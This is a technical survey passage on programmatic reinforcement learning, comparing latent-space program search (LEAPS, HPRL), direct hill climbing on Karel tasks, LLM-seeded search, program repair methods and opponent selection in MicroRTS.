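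SYMPOL rounds every sigmoid to 0 or 1 when the policy acts, so the agent always follows an ordinary tree. It ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, which gives a usable slope. Gradient descent can then choose both which input each test uses and the test's threshold. The tree starts at a fixed depth, and SYMPOL removes redundant branches afterwards, leaving about 50 nodes on average.

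SYMPOL has no final conversion step in which something could be lost. However, its gradient is only approximate, and changing a test near the top of the tree can send many situations down different branches. Marton and colleagues made training more stable by collecting more experience between updates as the policy improved. In most of their environments, SYMPOL performed about as well as neural policies.

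### DiPRL compared with neural policies

On tasks with a small set of actions, Hu and colleagues also trained PPO networks and used VIPER to distill them into decision trees. The table gives average rewards over three seeds.

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | MountainCar | DoorKey | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 500 | −62.57 | −98.57 | 0.97 | 283.11 |
| VIPER tree | 500 | −67.83 | −97.13 | 0.55 | 164.33 |
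| π-PRL program | 500 | −89.37 | −171.83 | 0.66 | 257.21 |
| DiPRL program | 500 | −79.93 | −110.79 | 0.95 | 260.21 |

PPO did better than DiPRL on four of the tasks and tied on CartPole, where both reached the maximum. The gap was very small on DoorKey and larger on Acrobot and LunarLander. DiPRL, which learns without a teacher, did much better than the distilled trees, which imitate one, on DoorKey and LunarLander, but worse on Acrobot and MountainCar.

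Discretization explains little of DiPRL's large lead over π-PRL on MountainCar, because the π-PRL mixture already scored −172.50 before extraction. Two failed runs at the minimum of −200 and one run at −117.5 would produce its standard deviation of 38.89. On LunarLander, the two methods differ by less than the variation between seeds.

PPO did much worse than DiPRL on the robot tasks, scoring −780 on HalfCheetah Hurdle and −657 on Ant CrossMaze. These results are weaker evidence about programs and networks in general, because Qiu and Zhu introduced the tasks for programs that can call pretrained neural skills.

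Ant CrossMaze is also the task where DiPRL's program earned a lower average reward than the π-PRL mixture, 220 compared with 363. Rewards varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 76 for DiPRL and 180 for the mixture. Despite the lower reward, DiPRL's robot finished closer to its goal, at an average distance of 1.76 compared with 2.79.

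## Is it easier to search program embeddings than programs?

The relaxations in the previous section blend the two branches of an "if" statement. Programs with loops, such as those in the Karel language, are harder to relax this way because a small change to a loop's condition can alter everything the agent does afterwards. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues proposed a different kind of continuous search for such programs, called LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis). LEAPS trains a neural network to translate between programs and vectors (lists of numbers), then searches for a vector whose program earns a high return.

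The vectors make up a latent program space, and a program's vector is its embedding. Each vector decodes into one ordinary program, so the search has no mixture to discretize at the end. If nearby vectors decode into programs that behave alike, the search can improve a policy gradually. The same space works for every task in the language, so training happens only once.

Trivedi and colleagues also tried training a network to write programs directly from reward, one token (a word or symbol of the program) at a time. The network rarely wrote loops or conditionals and tended to produce long lists of actions instead. They believe this happened because single actions bring reward sooner, so the network settles on them early in training.

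### How LEAPS builds its space

The training data are 50,000 different programs made by applying the grammar's rules at random, without regard to any task. They average about 18 tokens and never exceed 44.

LEAPS uses these programs to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder q reads a program ρ and outputs a small cloud of possible vectors z, and the decoder p tries to write the program again from a vector drawn from that cloud. The basic loss is

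$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \rho)}\left[\log p(\rho \mid z)\right] + \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid \rho) \,\Vert\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term is small when the decoder gives the original program a high probability. If the decoder gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9, the term is −10 log 0.9, or about 1.05. The second term pulls all the clouds toward the same bell-shaped distribution, p(z), so that vectors drawn from it usually decode into sensible programs. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

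This loss depends only on a program's text, which is a poor indicator of its behavior. "REPEAT 2 times: move" and "move, move" look different but do the same thing. LEAPS therefore adds two losses based on what programs do when they run.

One of them runs the original program and the decoder's copy from the same starting positions. It measures how many actions they share before they first differ, as a fraction of the longer run. If the original does "move, move, turnLeft, move" and the copy does "move, move, move", the match is 2/4 = 0.5. Running a program isn't differentiable, so Trivedi and colleagues train this part by reinforcement learning.

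The other loss uses a third network, which receives the vector and the robot's current situation and predicts the program's next action. It can do this well only if the vector carries information about the program's behavior, and ordinary gradients pass through the network to the encoder. LEAPS discards this network after training.

In a test where LEAPS had to find programs that reproduce the behavior of other programs, the average score was 0.67 with the text loss alone and 0.84 when Trivedi and colleagues added the two behavior losses, out of a maximum of 1.1. The space is still far from smooth. On programs not used in training, adding the behavior losses raised the average match between programs with nearby embeddings only from 0.22 to 0.27. Such programs therefore typically start to behave differently about a quarter of the way through a run.

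### One round of the search

LEAPS searches the space with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradients. Each round draws vectors around a center μ, tests their programs, and moves the center to the average of the best ones:

$$z_i = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i \in \text{best } E} z_i$$

Here ε_i is random noise, σ sets how far the sampled vectors spread around the center, and E is the number of vectors the search keeps. The search typically samples 32 or 64 vectors per round and keeps the best 5% to 20%.

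Take the task Harvester, where the robot starts in the bottom row of an 8×8 grid, facing east, and must pick up a marker from each of the 64 cells. The return is the share of markers collected. Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers and the center is (0, 0). The search draws 32 vectors, and (0.6, −0.2) decodes into

```
WHILE frontIsClear
    move
    pickMarker
```

This program clears the cells ahead of the robot and stops at the wall. It collects an average of 3.5 markers over the eight possible starting cells, for a return of about 0.05. Suppose this is one of the three best programs, and the other two have vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4). The new center is the average of all three vectors, (0.6, 0.1), and the next round draws 32 vectors around it.

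The search has never run the program at (0.6, 0.1), which may be unlike any of the three programs whose embeddings were averaged to reach that point. Averaging helps only if programs that lie between good programs in the embedding space tend to be good too.

On six Karel tasks, LEAPS did better than neural policies overall, though a neural policy scored 0.90 on Harvester and LEAPS scored 0.45. LEAPS scored 1.00, the maximum, on Maze, where the robot must find a marker in a maze, and on StairClimber, where it must climb stairs to reach one. These two scores are weak evidence about the quality of the search, because in a later experiment with a space of the same kind, the best of 1,000 randomly drawn programs solved both tasks.

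LEAPS got its lowest score, 0.18, on CleanHouse, where the robot must collect markers along the walls of many connected rooms. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble producing behavior more complex than its training programs produce. The solution they wrote by hand for Harvester was longer and more complex than most of the training programs.

### Choosing several embeddings in a row

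Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this limit in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*. They also wanted to fix how LEAPS scores programs. It uses only the total return, which doesn't show which part of a program earned the reward.

A method called HPRL builds a policy from a sequence of shorter programs. A neural network, the meta-policy, takes the grid as input and outputs a vector. HPRL decodes the vector into a program and runs it until it finishes or has taken 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the program's reward and the current grid, and outputs the next vector. After five rounds, HPRL joins the five programs, each up to 40 tokens long, into one of up to 200 tokens. If the second program picks up a marker, for example, the meta-policy gets the reward for that program right away. On CleanHouse and another task, the meta-policy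 learned more slowly when the researchers withheld all reward until the fifth program had finished.

They also built a new training set of one million programs, leaving out those that undo their own actions, such as turning left and then right. A smaller space made the meta-policy's choice easier, so they compressed the vectors from 256 numbers to 64. With only 16 numbers, the decoder reproduced 82% of programs instead of 98%, and the score on CleanHouse fell from 1.00 to 0.47. They dropped the loss that compares runs of the original program and its decoded copy, because it made training slow and unstable without significant benefit.

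HPRL solved all six of the original Karel tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested whether it could go beyond its training programs by having it imitate long sequences of actions. For targets of 25 tokens, HPRL and LEAPS reproduced the behavior about equally well, scoring 0.60 and 0.59 out of 1. For the longest targets, at 100 tokens, HPRL scored 0.26 and LEAPS 0.13, so neither came close to reproducing the behavior.

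Some of the improvement came from the new training programs. With these, LEAPS's score on Harvester rose from 0.45 to 0.82 without a meta-policy. On Seeder, where the robot must put a marker in every cell, LEAPS scored 0.57, almost the same as HPRL's 0.58.

HPRL also leaves part of the policy in a neural network. A Karel program can check only the agent's own cell and the walls next to it, while the meta-policy takes the whole grid as input and can choose different programs for different maps. The joined program doesn't show why the meta-policy chose each part. Later methods make the switching explicit by treating each program as a mode of a state machine.

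### Hill climbing on the programs themselves

In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) were the first to compare LEAPS and HPRL with a simple search over programs. They doubted that vectors would be easier to search, because the latent space also has many dimensions and scoring a vector still requires running a program.

Their hill climber starts from a random program and makes 250 variants of it, each by replacing a randomly chosen part with a new one generated from the grammar. If a variant earns a higher return, the search continues from that variant. If none does, the search has reached a local maximum and restarts from a new random program. The programs have roughly the same size limits as LEAPS's training programs, and the random choices follow the same probabilities.

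Carvalho and colleagues also wrote a stronger search for the latent space, cross-entropy beam search (CEBS). It keeps the 16 best vectors and searches around each, instead of averaging the best ones into one center.

Each run of either search could use up to one million program evaluations, and the results are averages over 32 runs. Each evaluation runs the program from 16 starting positions, so the budget is 16 million episodes per run. The table gives previously published scores for LEAPS and HPRL. The methods' budgets are measured in different units.

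| Method | Searches over | Budget per run | CleanHouse | Harvester | DoorKey | OneStroke | Seeder | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | Vectors | Until it converges or reaches a step limit | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| HPRL | Sequences of vectors | 25 million training steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| CEBS | Vectors | 1 million programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
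| Hill climbing | Programs | 1 million programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In OneStroke, the robot must visit every cell exactly once. In Snake, it collects markers while avoiding a tail that grows with each marker. The HPRL paper itself gives slightly lower scores for Snake, 0.21 for LEAPS and 0.28 for HPRL.

Hill climbing scored highest or tied for highest on every task, with its largest leads on Snake and DoorKey. In DoorKey, half of the return comes from picking up the key and half from reaching the goal in the next room. A program that reliably picks up the key but never reaches the goal scores 0.50. Small changes to that program rarely make it reach the goal and often stop it from picking up the key. The latent methods averaged 0.50, while some hill-climbing runs solved the whole task.

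CEBS also searches a latent space, but it scored 1.00 on Seeder and Harvester, about twice as much as LEAPS. LEAPS's low scores on these tasks therefore don't show that its space lacked good programs. They were probably due in large part to its search algorithm, the cross-entropy method.

Generating a variant also takes much less time when the search works on programs directly, because it doesn't have to run a decoder network. Carvalho and colleagues measured 0.0021 seconds for a program and 0.0293 for a vector. At those rates, a million variants would take 35 minutes as programs and about eight hours as vectors, not counting simulation or autoencoder training.

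### How often each space leads to a good program

Carvalho and colleagues ran the same hill climber in both the latent space and the program space, to separate the effect of the space from that of the search method. They first tested whether the latent space places programs with similar behavior closer together. Starting from 1,000 random programs, they made up to ten random changes in a row and measured how long each new program acted like the original, using the same kind of match that LEAPS uses in training.

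Neighbors were about as similar in the program space, where programs are edited directly, as in the latent space that LEAPS learns. Very small steps in the latent space gave more similar neighbors, but partly because the decoder often returned the original program. Similarity between neighbors therefore can't explain why one space was easier to search.

They then measured how likely a single climb, with no restarts, is to reach a given return g:

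$$\text{convergence rate}(g) = P(\text{best return found in one climb} \ge g)$$

The rate for each task and space is an estimate from 10,000 starting programs. Across a wide range of target returns, the rate for programs was never lower than the rate for vectors and was often much higher. Smaller tests with 10 and 1,000 variants per step, instead of 250, also favored programs. The latent space has more places where a climb gets stuck than the program space does.

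The rates for returns above 0.5 on DoorKey and Snake were low in both spaces, but restarts make even a low rate useful. Suppose a climb takes ten steps of 250 variants each, so that a search of one million variants allows 400 climbs. If one climb in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. If five in 1,000 succeed, it is about 87%.

None of the 10,000 ordinary climbs in the latent space exceeded a return of 0.5 on DoorKey, but the space contains better programs. Carvalho and colleagues took a program that the direct search had found, with a return of 0.94, and encoded it as a vector. The decoder turned the vector into a different program, which scored −0.5, but a climb from that point reached 0.72.

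The starting programs don't explain the difference either. When Carvalho and colleagues swapped them, so that hill climbing began with programs decoded from random vectors and the latent searches began with programs from the grammar, the results changed little.

### What defenders of latent spaces can reply

These experiments tested the kind of space LEAPS learns, and a better space might give a different result. Carvalho and colleagues call learning a helpful space an open problem. They suggest that it would have to contain fewer programs, guide the search more reliably toward good ones, or both. HPRL's new dataset shows that the choice of training programs alone can make a large difference.

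Karel may also be too small a language for compression to help. Its programs in these tests have at most about 45 tokens, and a million random edits can explore many of them. Gumin and colleagues note that researchers have tested direct, latent and language-model-guided search mainly on small grid worlds. In a much larger language, random edits might almost never produce a useful program, while a decoder trained on sensible programs would still produce sensible ones. No experiment here tests that possibility.

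Unequal budgets somewhat weaken the comparison with HPRL. Its 25 million training steps make up 5 million episodes of five programs each, fewer than the 16 million episodes that hill climbing could use. The difference matters less for LEAPS, because Carvalho and colleagues also ran their own version of the cross-entropy method with the larger budget and got results close to the published ones in most cases. It doesn't affect the measurement of single climbs, which used the same search method and the same number of variants per step in both spaces.

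Training once for many tasks is also less of an advantage than it first appears. Direct search requires no training, so searching a latent space saves effort only if it finds programs in fewer evaluations. The latent space may also need retraining when the rules change. Hill climbing's lead grew in a harder version of Karel, where an invalid action such as walking into a wall ends the episode. Carvalho and colleagues suspect this is because the autoencoder learned from runs under the old rules.

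Latent spaces are based on the idea that a search should consider programs' behavior as well as their text. That idea has held up better than the learned vectors. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) applies it without learning a space. A language model writes 100 programs for a Karel task, and the system breaks them into pieces. It keeps only pieces that behave differently from one another, as Moraes and Lelis did for their MicroRTS library. A hill climber then uses these pieces for 60% of its edits.

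On the harder version of Karel, this search often needed far fewer episodes than ordinary hill climbing, even though the language model's best complete program did poorly by itself. On DoorKey and Seeder, even pieces taken from random programs beat ordinary hill climbing, so the benefit on those two tasks didn't depend on the language model's knowledge.

### Starting from a language model's programs

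A language model can also provide the programs from which a search starts. Max Liu and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations this way in their 2024 Karel study. GPT-4 writes the initial programs, first in Python, and hill climbing then improves them, testing 32 variants per step at first and up to 2,048 later.

On DoorKey, the search converged after about 500,000 evaluations, while earlier methods, including ordinary hill climbing, had not converged after a million. Each evaluation covers 32 starting positions, so even the faster search used about 16 million episodes.

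The amount of search still needed depended on the task. Before any search, GPT-4's best programs averaged 1.00 on StairClimber, 0.90 on Seeder and 0.63 on DoorKey, but only 0.29 on CleanHouse and 0.09 on Snake. The DoorKey programs often had the right two stages but navigated badly, a flaw that random edits could fix. Asking GPT-4 to revise its own DoorKey programs brought little improvement after the second round.

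In the study's second comparison of the two spaces, all the searches started from the same GPT-4 programs, and hill climbing on programs did better than any of the latent searches on DoorKey and CleanHouse. Some of the difference may arise at the start, because a latent search must first encode each starting program, and the decoder may return a worse one, as it did in the DoorKey example above. Shao-Hua Sun, a co-author of both LEAPS and HPRL, also worked on this study, so the evidence for direct search doesn't come only from critics of latent spaces.

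### A transformer that builds programs rule by rule

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, October 2026) uses LEAPS's 50,000 programs differently. It treats writing a program as a reinforcement learning task of its own. The state is an unfinished program, and each action applies one grammar rule to one of its unfinished parts. The reward is zero until the program is complete, and then equals the program's return in Karel.

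The network that chooses the rules is a decision transformer, which learns from recorded sequences of states, actions and the reward still to come. Given an unfinished program, it predicts the next rule. Krishnan and colleagues changed the original decision transformer so that it can choose only rules that apply. Their method doesn't search a latent space or edit finished programs.

The transformer matched or beat LEAPS on five of the six original tasks while exploring 28 to 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS. The maximum return in this comparison is 1.1. On CleanHouse, the transformer scored 0.23 after 59 programs, and LEAPS scored 0.16 after 3,627. On TopOff, where the robot must put a second marker on every marker in a row, LEAPS scored higher, with 0.80 against 0.66, but explored 30,278 programs compared with the transformer's 63.

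These counts leave out the evaluations needed to score the training programs. A decision transformer learns from examples labeled with their rewards, and scoring 50,000 programs on a task takes more evaluations than LEAPS used on any of the six tasks. The method would save evaluations overall if one set of scores could be used for many tasks, but a program's return on Harvester is a poor predictor of its return in a maze. LEAPS also averaged only 0.74 on StairClimber here, with large differences between runs, whereas it solved the task every time in the original 2021 experiments.

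Krishnan and colleagues did not compare the transformer with hill climbing, which scored 1.00 on all six tasks, including CleanHouse, in the 2024 experiments. Hill climbing could use up to a million evaluations, so it is unclear which method would find better programs if both could test only a few dozen.

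## How far can local edits improve a program, and what do they cost?

Hill climbing did best on the Karel tasks without using a latent space or gradients. It needs only a rule for making small changes to a program. The programs one change away form that program's neighborhood.

Most edit rules work on the program's syntax tree, where a statement such as WHILE sits above the condition and the code it controls. The standard edit replaces one part of the tree with code generated at random from the grammar. If that part is a condition, the edit swaps one test for another. Other edits change a constant, such as the −6.6 in the CartPole program or the number of times a REPEAT loop runs.

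### One round of hill climbing

Take the Harvester program from the previous section:

```
WHILE frontIsClear
    move
    pickMarker
```

The table compares it with five of its neighbors. As before, the robot starts in the bottom row, facing east, on a grid of 64 markers. The figures are averages over the eight possible starting cells.

| Edit | Markers collected | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.055 |
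| Replace *pickMarker* with "IF markersPresent: pickMarker" | 3.5 | 0.055 |
| Replace *pickMarker* with "pickMarker, turnLeft" | 3.5 | 0.055 |
| Replace *frontIsClear* with *rightIsClear* | 0 | 0 |
| Replace *move* with "pickMarker, move" | 4.4 | 0.068 |
| Replace *pickMarker* with "pickMarker, IF not frontIsClear: turnLeft" | 24.5 | 0.383 |

If the search generated these five, it would move to the last one, which sends the robot around the edge of the grid. It would continue from there and restart once no neighbor scores higher.

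The best edit is also very unlikely. With the grammar probabilities that Carvalho and colleagues use, a regrown statement takes exactly that form about once in 830,000 tries, while "PickMarker, move" comes up once in 1,000. With 250 neighbors per round, a climb will usually advance through small gains like the one from "PickMarker, move", unless some other edit has a similar effect to the best one.

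### Why most edits don't help

The first edit in the table leaves the robot's actions unchanged, because every cell it enters has a marker. Testing such a neighbor uses simulation time and gives the search no new information. The second edit makes the robot circle a block of four cells, but its average return does not change. The search accepts an edit only when the return rises, so it rejects both.

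Other edits break behavior that worked. With *rightIsClear*, the robot never moves, because the wall is on its right and the test is false from the start. The rest of the program is as good as before, but the return doesn't reflect that.

Random variation in returns can also make the search accept a program that is no better than the current one. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the search averages ten episodes per program. Each average then has a typical error of about 0.06. Among 1,000 neighbors that are all as good as the current program, the highest average will be about 0.2 too high. The search moves to that neighbor, and every later candidate has to beat its inflated score.

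Carvalho and colleagues avoid this by testing every program from the same 16 starting positions in a world without randomness, although a program may then suit only those 16. Gumin and colleagues run programs on 5 to 50 random levels and count only each program's worst result, so lucky levels can't raise its score. This also saves time, because the search can drop a program as soon as one result falls below the best program's worst. They test the hardest levels first, and needed only 1.07 runs per program on average.

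However, the worst result can be a poor guide to typical performance. In the game MouseCats, Gumin and colleagues' neural network averaged 3,031 points, but its official score was 595.

### Ten million steps or none

Testing 1,000 neighbors for 10 episodes each, at 1,000 steps per episode, takes 10 million simulator steps. A climb of 20 such rounds takes 200 million.

Now suppose a neural oracle has labeled 10,000 stored situations with the actions it would take. The search can score each neighbor by how closely its actions match those labels. The neighbors still have to compute 10 million actions in total, but the simulator doesn't run, which makes large neighborhoods practical when the simulator is slow.

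The saving depends on trusting the oracle's labels, which can be wrong. The oracle has learned mostly from situations it reaches itself, but a half-finished program reaches others. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) warns that the oracle may make mistakes in those unusual situations, so adding them to the data doesn't always help.

A label can also be wrong for the program even when it is right for the oracle. A network that steers very precisely may do best by driving close to a wall. A program that steers less precisely should keep its distance, but the labels train it to drive close to the wall too. Overall, imitation can lose much of the teacher's performance. The decision trees that Hu and colleagues distilled for DoorKey scored little more than half as much as their teacher.

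A compromise is to rank all the neighbors by how closely they match the labels and run only the top ones in the simulator. In the example, running the top 10 would take 100,000 steps, 1% of the number needed to run them all. This would still miss any good program that behaves very differently from the oracle.

### Starting each projection from the last program

PROPEL's projection step looks for a program that imitates the current teacher. The 2022 method starts this search from the program found in the previous round, so the program can grow over many rounds. Its experiments use a fixed teacher, and combining the method with PROPEL's changing teacher is left to future work.

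The search visits every part of the program and tries every replacement that is up to four levels deep and has the right type, such as a number where the program needs one. Replacements can reuse the old code, which counts as one level, so a single edit can put a long formula inside a new "if". In a preliminary test on programs with known answers, one round with replacements five levels deep took about as many evaluations as 20 rounds at four.

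The main task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The language had seven constants and seven listed functions, including "if", addition, multiplication and a comparison. Each search started from five recorded episodes of the teacher. After every round, the latest program ran for two more episodes, and the teacher labeled the situations it reached.

When the teacher was a handwritten program, the search found an effective policy after about ten rounds, but not the original program. When the teacher was a neural network, four rounds were enough for a short program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. With θ as the angle from upright and ω as the angular velocity, the program is

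$$\text{torque} = \sin\theta \cdot \cos\left(e^{\,\text{sign}(\omega - 1 + e^{2\cos\theta})}\right)$$

This expression, found by the search, works as a conditional without using "if". Unless its input is exactly 0, the sign function returns 1 or −1, so the cosine has only two possible values. The torque is −0.91 sin θ when ω + e^(2 cos θ) exceeds 1, and 0.93 sin θ when it is below 1.

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 function calls and arguments. It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better, and it was much harder to read. A search that rewards only similarity to the network doesn't penalize length, so it can keep making the program longer.

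At 200 steps per episode, collecting data for 56 rounds takes about 23,000 simulated steps, while training the network took 5 million. The labels therefore make the search efficient only for someone who already has a teacher network or will use one for many searches. The evidence also comes from only one task, which has two state variables.

### Choosing neighbors by behavior

Moraes and Lelis measured how often an edit has no effect in MicroRTS. They made 1,000 neighbors of each of 50 random programs and played them on three maps. On average, 19% of the neighbors took exactly the same actions as the original.

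The library of code fragments reduces this waste because any two of its fragments behave differently in at least one of 400 recorded game situations. When edits used only fragments from this library, only 1% of neighboring programs behaved like the original.

In the full search, 80% of edits use the library and 20% regenerate code from the grammar. The search tests 1,000 neighbors per round and adds new behaviors to the library as it finds them.

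Moraes and Lelis compared policies after equal numbers of games. The library search produced much stronger policies on five of the six test maps. On the sixth, a very simple strategy was already strong, and the methods did about equally well. The published curves don't give a single figure for how many evaluations the library saves.

Avoiding duplicates can explain only a small part of the library search's advantage. Reducing the share of wasted tests from 19% to 1% gives the search at most 22% more distinct behaviors for the same number of evaluations. The fragments also come from a search for strong play on another map, so they probably contain useful code that random edits would take a long time to assemble. Another search, which started from the finished strategy for that map, was stronger than the ordinary search on most maps but weaker than the library search. This suggests that many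 reusable pieces help more than one good program.

### Filling holes in a larger program

Small edits struggle when a program needs several new parts at once. This is where Gumin and colleagues' coding agent, which leaves a gap for exhaustive search to fill, can help. For a game with balls to throw, the agent might write:

```
if my hands are empty
then if I am the attacker
     then go to the target
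     else HOLE
else use the object I hold
```

The search builds every expression that could fill the hole, starting with the smallest, and tests each completed program in the simulator. The agent sees the best results and can then revise the structure, allow larger expressions or choose a different hole.

The list of banned forms, called antipatterns, keeps this manageable because banning one small expression also removes every larger expression that would contain it. In a toy grammar where an expression is either x or f(E, E), banning f as the second argument cuts the number of expressions at most four levels deep from 677 to five. In the example above, the program reaches the hole only when the character is empty-handed and not the attacker, so testing either fact there would be redundant and the agent can ban those tests too.

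Each method had 20 minutes per game. The scores are averages over 14 games, relative to exhaustive search.

| Method | Score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search alone | 1.00 | 1.99 million |
| Both combined | 1.23 | 171,000 |

The combined method beat exhaustive search in 12 games, tied in one and lost in Dodgeball, where it scored 9 to exhaustive search's 12. It tested fewer than a tenth as many programs, because it spent 91% of its time waiting for the language model. The agent's outlines let it reach much larger programs. In a game where a mouse has to press a button to create cheese while avoiding cats, exhaustive search only reached expressions of size 18 and scored 7. The combined method used outlines of up to size 69 and scored 12.

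The coding agent alone beat exhaustive search only in Pathfinding. In ButtonCheese, which has no cats, the search found that the mouse should press the button until cheese fills the map and only then collect it. The agent missed this tactic. When Gumin and colleagues showed it the winning program, its explanation for the miss was a narrow view of the task and too little exploration. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, and stronger models have appeared since, so its score of 0.76 may be out of date.

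### What a repair can fix

Wrong thresholds are the easiest fault to correct. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) describes a way to correct them in soccer robots that switch between modes such as approaching the ball and kicking it. A person marks a moment when the robot was in the wrong mode and names the right one. An SMT solver, the kind of software that fitted NDPS's programs for CartPole, then looks for the smallest change to the parameters that would have produced the right mode.

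In one example, the robot should have kicked a ball that lay 40 units to its side, but the rule required this distance to be less than half of a parameter set to 80. Since 40 is not less than 40, the robot kept approaching. Raising the parameter to 80.5 fixes the error.

Two corrections raised one robot's success rate in simulation from 42% to 89%, while an expert who spent 30 minutes adjusting the parameters by hand reached 44%. In a related test, an exhaustive search of parameter settings also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of processor time, compared with 10 milliseconds for the correction-based method. On a real robot, five corrections in two rounds raised the success rate from about 25% to about 85%. The method assumes that the program already has all the modes and transitions it needs.

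A missing branch requires new code, but the edit can still be small. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes repairs to an agent's written rules for simulated household tasks. The first round of edits added what the agent needed to pick up and place objects, the second covered using a light, and the third covered cleaning, heating and cooling. Each group of tasks went from complete failure to complete success, and no group that already worked got worse. This is partly because the system rejected any edit that failed a check for such damage.

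People can also make repairs like these. When Trivedi and colleagues asked participants to improve LEAPS's programs for three tasks, three edits raised performance by 97% on average and five edits by 125%.

Every repair may break something that worked before, and checking for such damage can be slow. *SCOPE* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) speeds up these checks for robot programs written by a language model. It records every command and sensor response in a successful run, then runs the edited program against the recording. If the edited program makes exactly the same requests to the end, it would have succeeded in that run too, provided that the recording captures everything that matters and nothing is random. A replay took 5% to 7% of the original running time. About 40% to 60% of the checks matched completely. The others needed a new run, because a program that departs from the recording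 may still succeed.

Local edits cannot fix a program whose overall structure is wrong. For example, a robot may drop an object while lifting it because its grasp is unstable, and changing the lifting height will not help. Shu and colleagues therefore have the language model choose whether to repair a detail, redesign a stage or replace the whole strategy. Without this explicit choice, average success fell by about three percentage points on each of two sets of tasks, though results varied by more than that between runs.

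One physical robot had to put a cube into a basket, but its gripper blocked its view of the cube at close range. When it backed up far enough to see the cube, it could not reach it. Adjusting the distance could not have solved the problem, because the robot needed to see the cube from one place and grasp it from another. The program that worked stores the cube's position before the robot approaches.

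## How are strategies written as programs found for real-time strategy games?

In a two-player game, a program's return depends on its opponent as well as on the program itself, so a search method needs a way to choose opponents for its programs. Most research on this problem uses MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game made for AI experiments. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues explain in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2018) that MicroRTS keeps the research problems of such games but leaves out the engineering work that a commercial game like StarCraft requires.

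Two players compete on a grid map. Workers can collect resources, construct buildings and fight. A base stores resources and trains workers, and a barracks trains light, heavy and ranged combat units. A player wins by eliminating all the opponent's units. Under the microRTS competition's *General Rules*, both players act at the same time, and actions take time to complete. Each player has 100 milliseconds to choose orders for all their units. If ten units have six options each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of orders.

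For years there was also no strong neural oracle to imitate. COAC and Mayari, both written by people, won the 2020 and 2021 competitions. RAISocketAI, which won in 2023, was the first winner trained with deep reinforcement learning.

### A strategy that beat a champion

Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, print a strategy that their search found for a 24×24 map. It won every match against COAC. With the commands written out, it reads:

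```
for each unit u
    if u is not a worker
        move u toward the ally with the least health
    train ranged units
for each unit u
    attack if an enemy is in range
    build a barracks
for each unit u
    harvest, using 4 workers
    attack the enemy with the least health
```

The program runs from the top whenever the player can act. Once a unit has an order, later lines can't change it, so earlier lines have priority. At first there is no barracks, so the line that trains ranged units has no effect, and the workers harvest until the player has enough resources to build a barracks. From then on, training ranged units uses up all the resources, so the original program only ever builds one barracks, though it allows up to 100. The ranged units stay close together, shoot at enemies in range, and otherwise go after the enemy with the least health.

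The language has loops, conditionals, 14 tests and seven commands. Counting every combination of unit type, direction, number and target, there are 999 versions of the seven commands, although some make no sense, such as training a base. The commands are high-level. An attack command, for example, chooses a target and finds a path to it, so the search doesn't have to produce code for walking around walls. However, a program can't order a unit to move one square to the right.

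### Choosing the next opponent

Let U(p, q) be the result when program p plays program q: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With L as the set of programs in the language, the goal is to find

$$\max_{p \in L}\ \min_{q \in L}\ U(p, q)$$

The search looks for the program whose worst result against any opponent in the language is as good as possible. It cannot try every opponent, so it has to use a few and keep changing them.

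The choice matters because players don't always form a simple ranking. In a tournament that Mariño and colleagues ran in 2021, one programmer's script had a 100% win rate on a 24×24 map against Worker Rush, a script that keeps training workers and sending them to attack. Worker Rush had a 90% win rate against a tree-search player, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves. That player had an 85% win rate against the programmer's script.

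Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing Well Your Opponents*, compare three standard ways of choosing opponents, all of which repeatedly look for a best response, meaning the strategy that does best against the current opponent:

- Iterated best response uses only the latest strategy as the opponent.
- Fictitious play uses all the strategies found so far, with equal weight for each time one was added.
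- Double oracle works out the best mix of the strategies found so far and uses that mix as the opponent.

The table shows what happens if each method starts with rock. Each cell gives the opponent and then the best response to it.

| Round | Iterated best response | Fictitious play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock → paper | Rock → paper | Rock → paper |
| 2 | Paper → scissors | ½ rock, ½ paper → paper | Paper → scissors |
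| 3 | Scissors → rock | ⅓ rock, ⅔ paper → paper or scissors | ⅓ of each → nothing beats it |
| 4 | Rock → paper | ¼ rock, ½ paper, ¼ scissors → scissors | Finished |

Iterated best response returns to rock after three rounds and repeats the cycle forever. In fictitious play, the best response also keeps changing, but the shares of the three moves gradually approach one third each. (Round 4 assumes fictitious play chose scissors in the tie.) Double oracle reaches the equal mix in three rounds. In its second round it faces only paper, because paper is the better of the two moves it has found.

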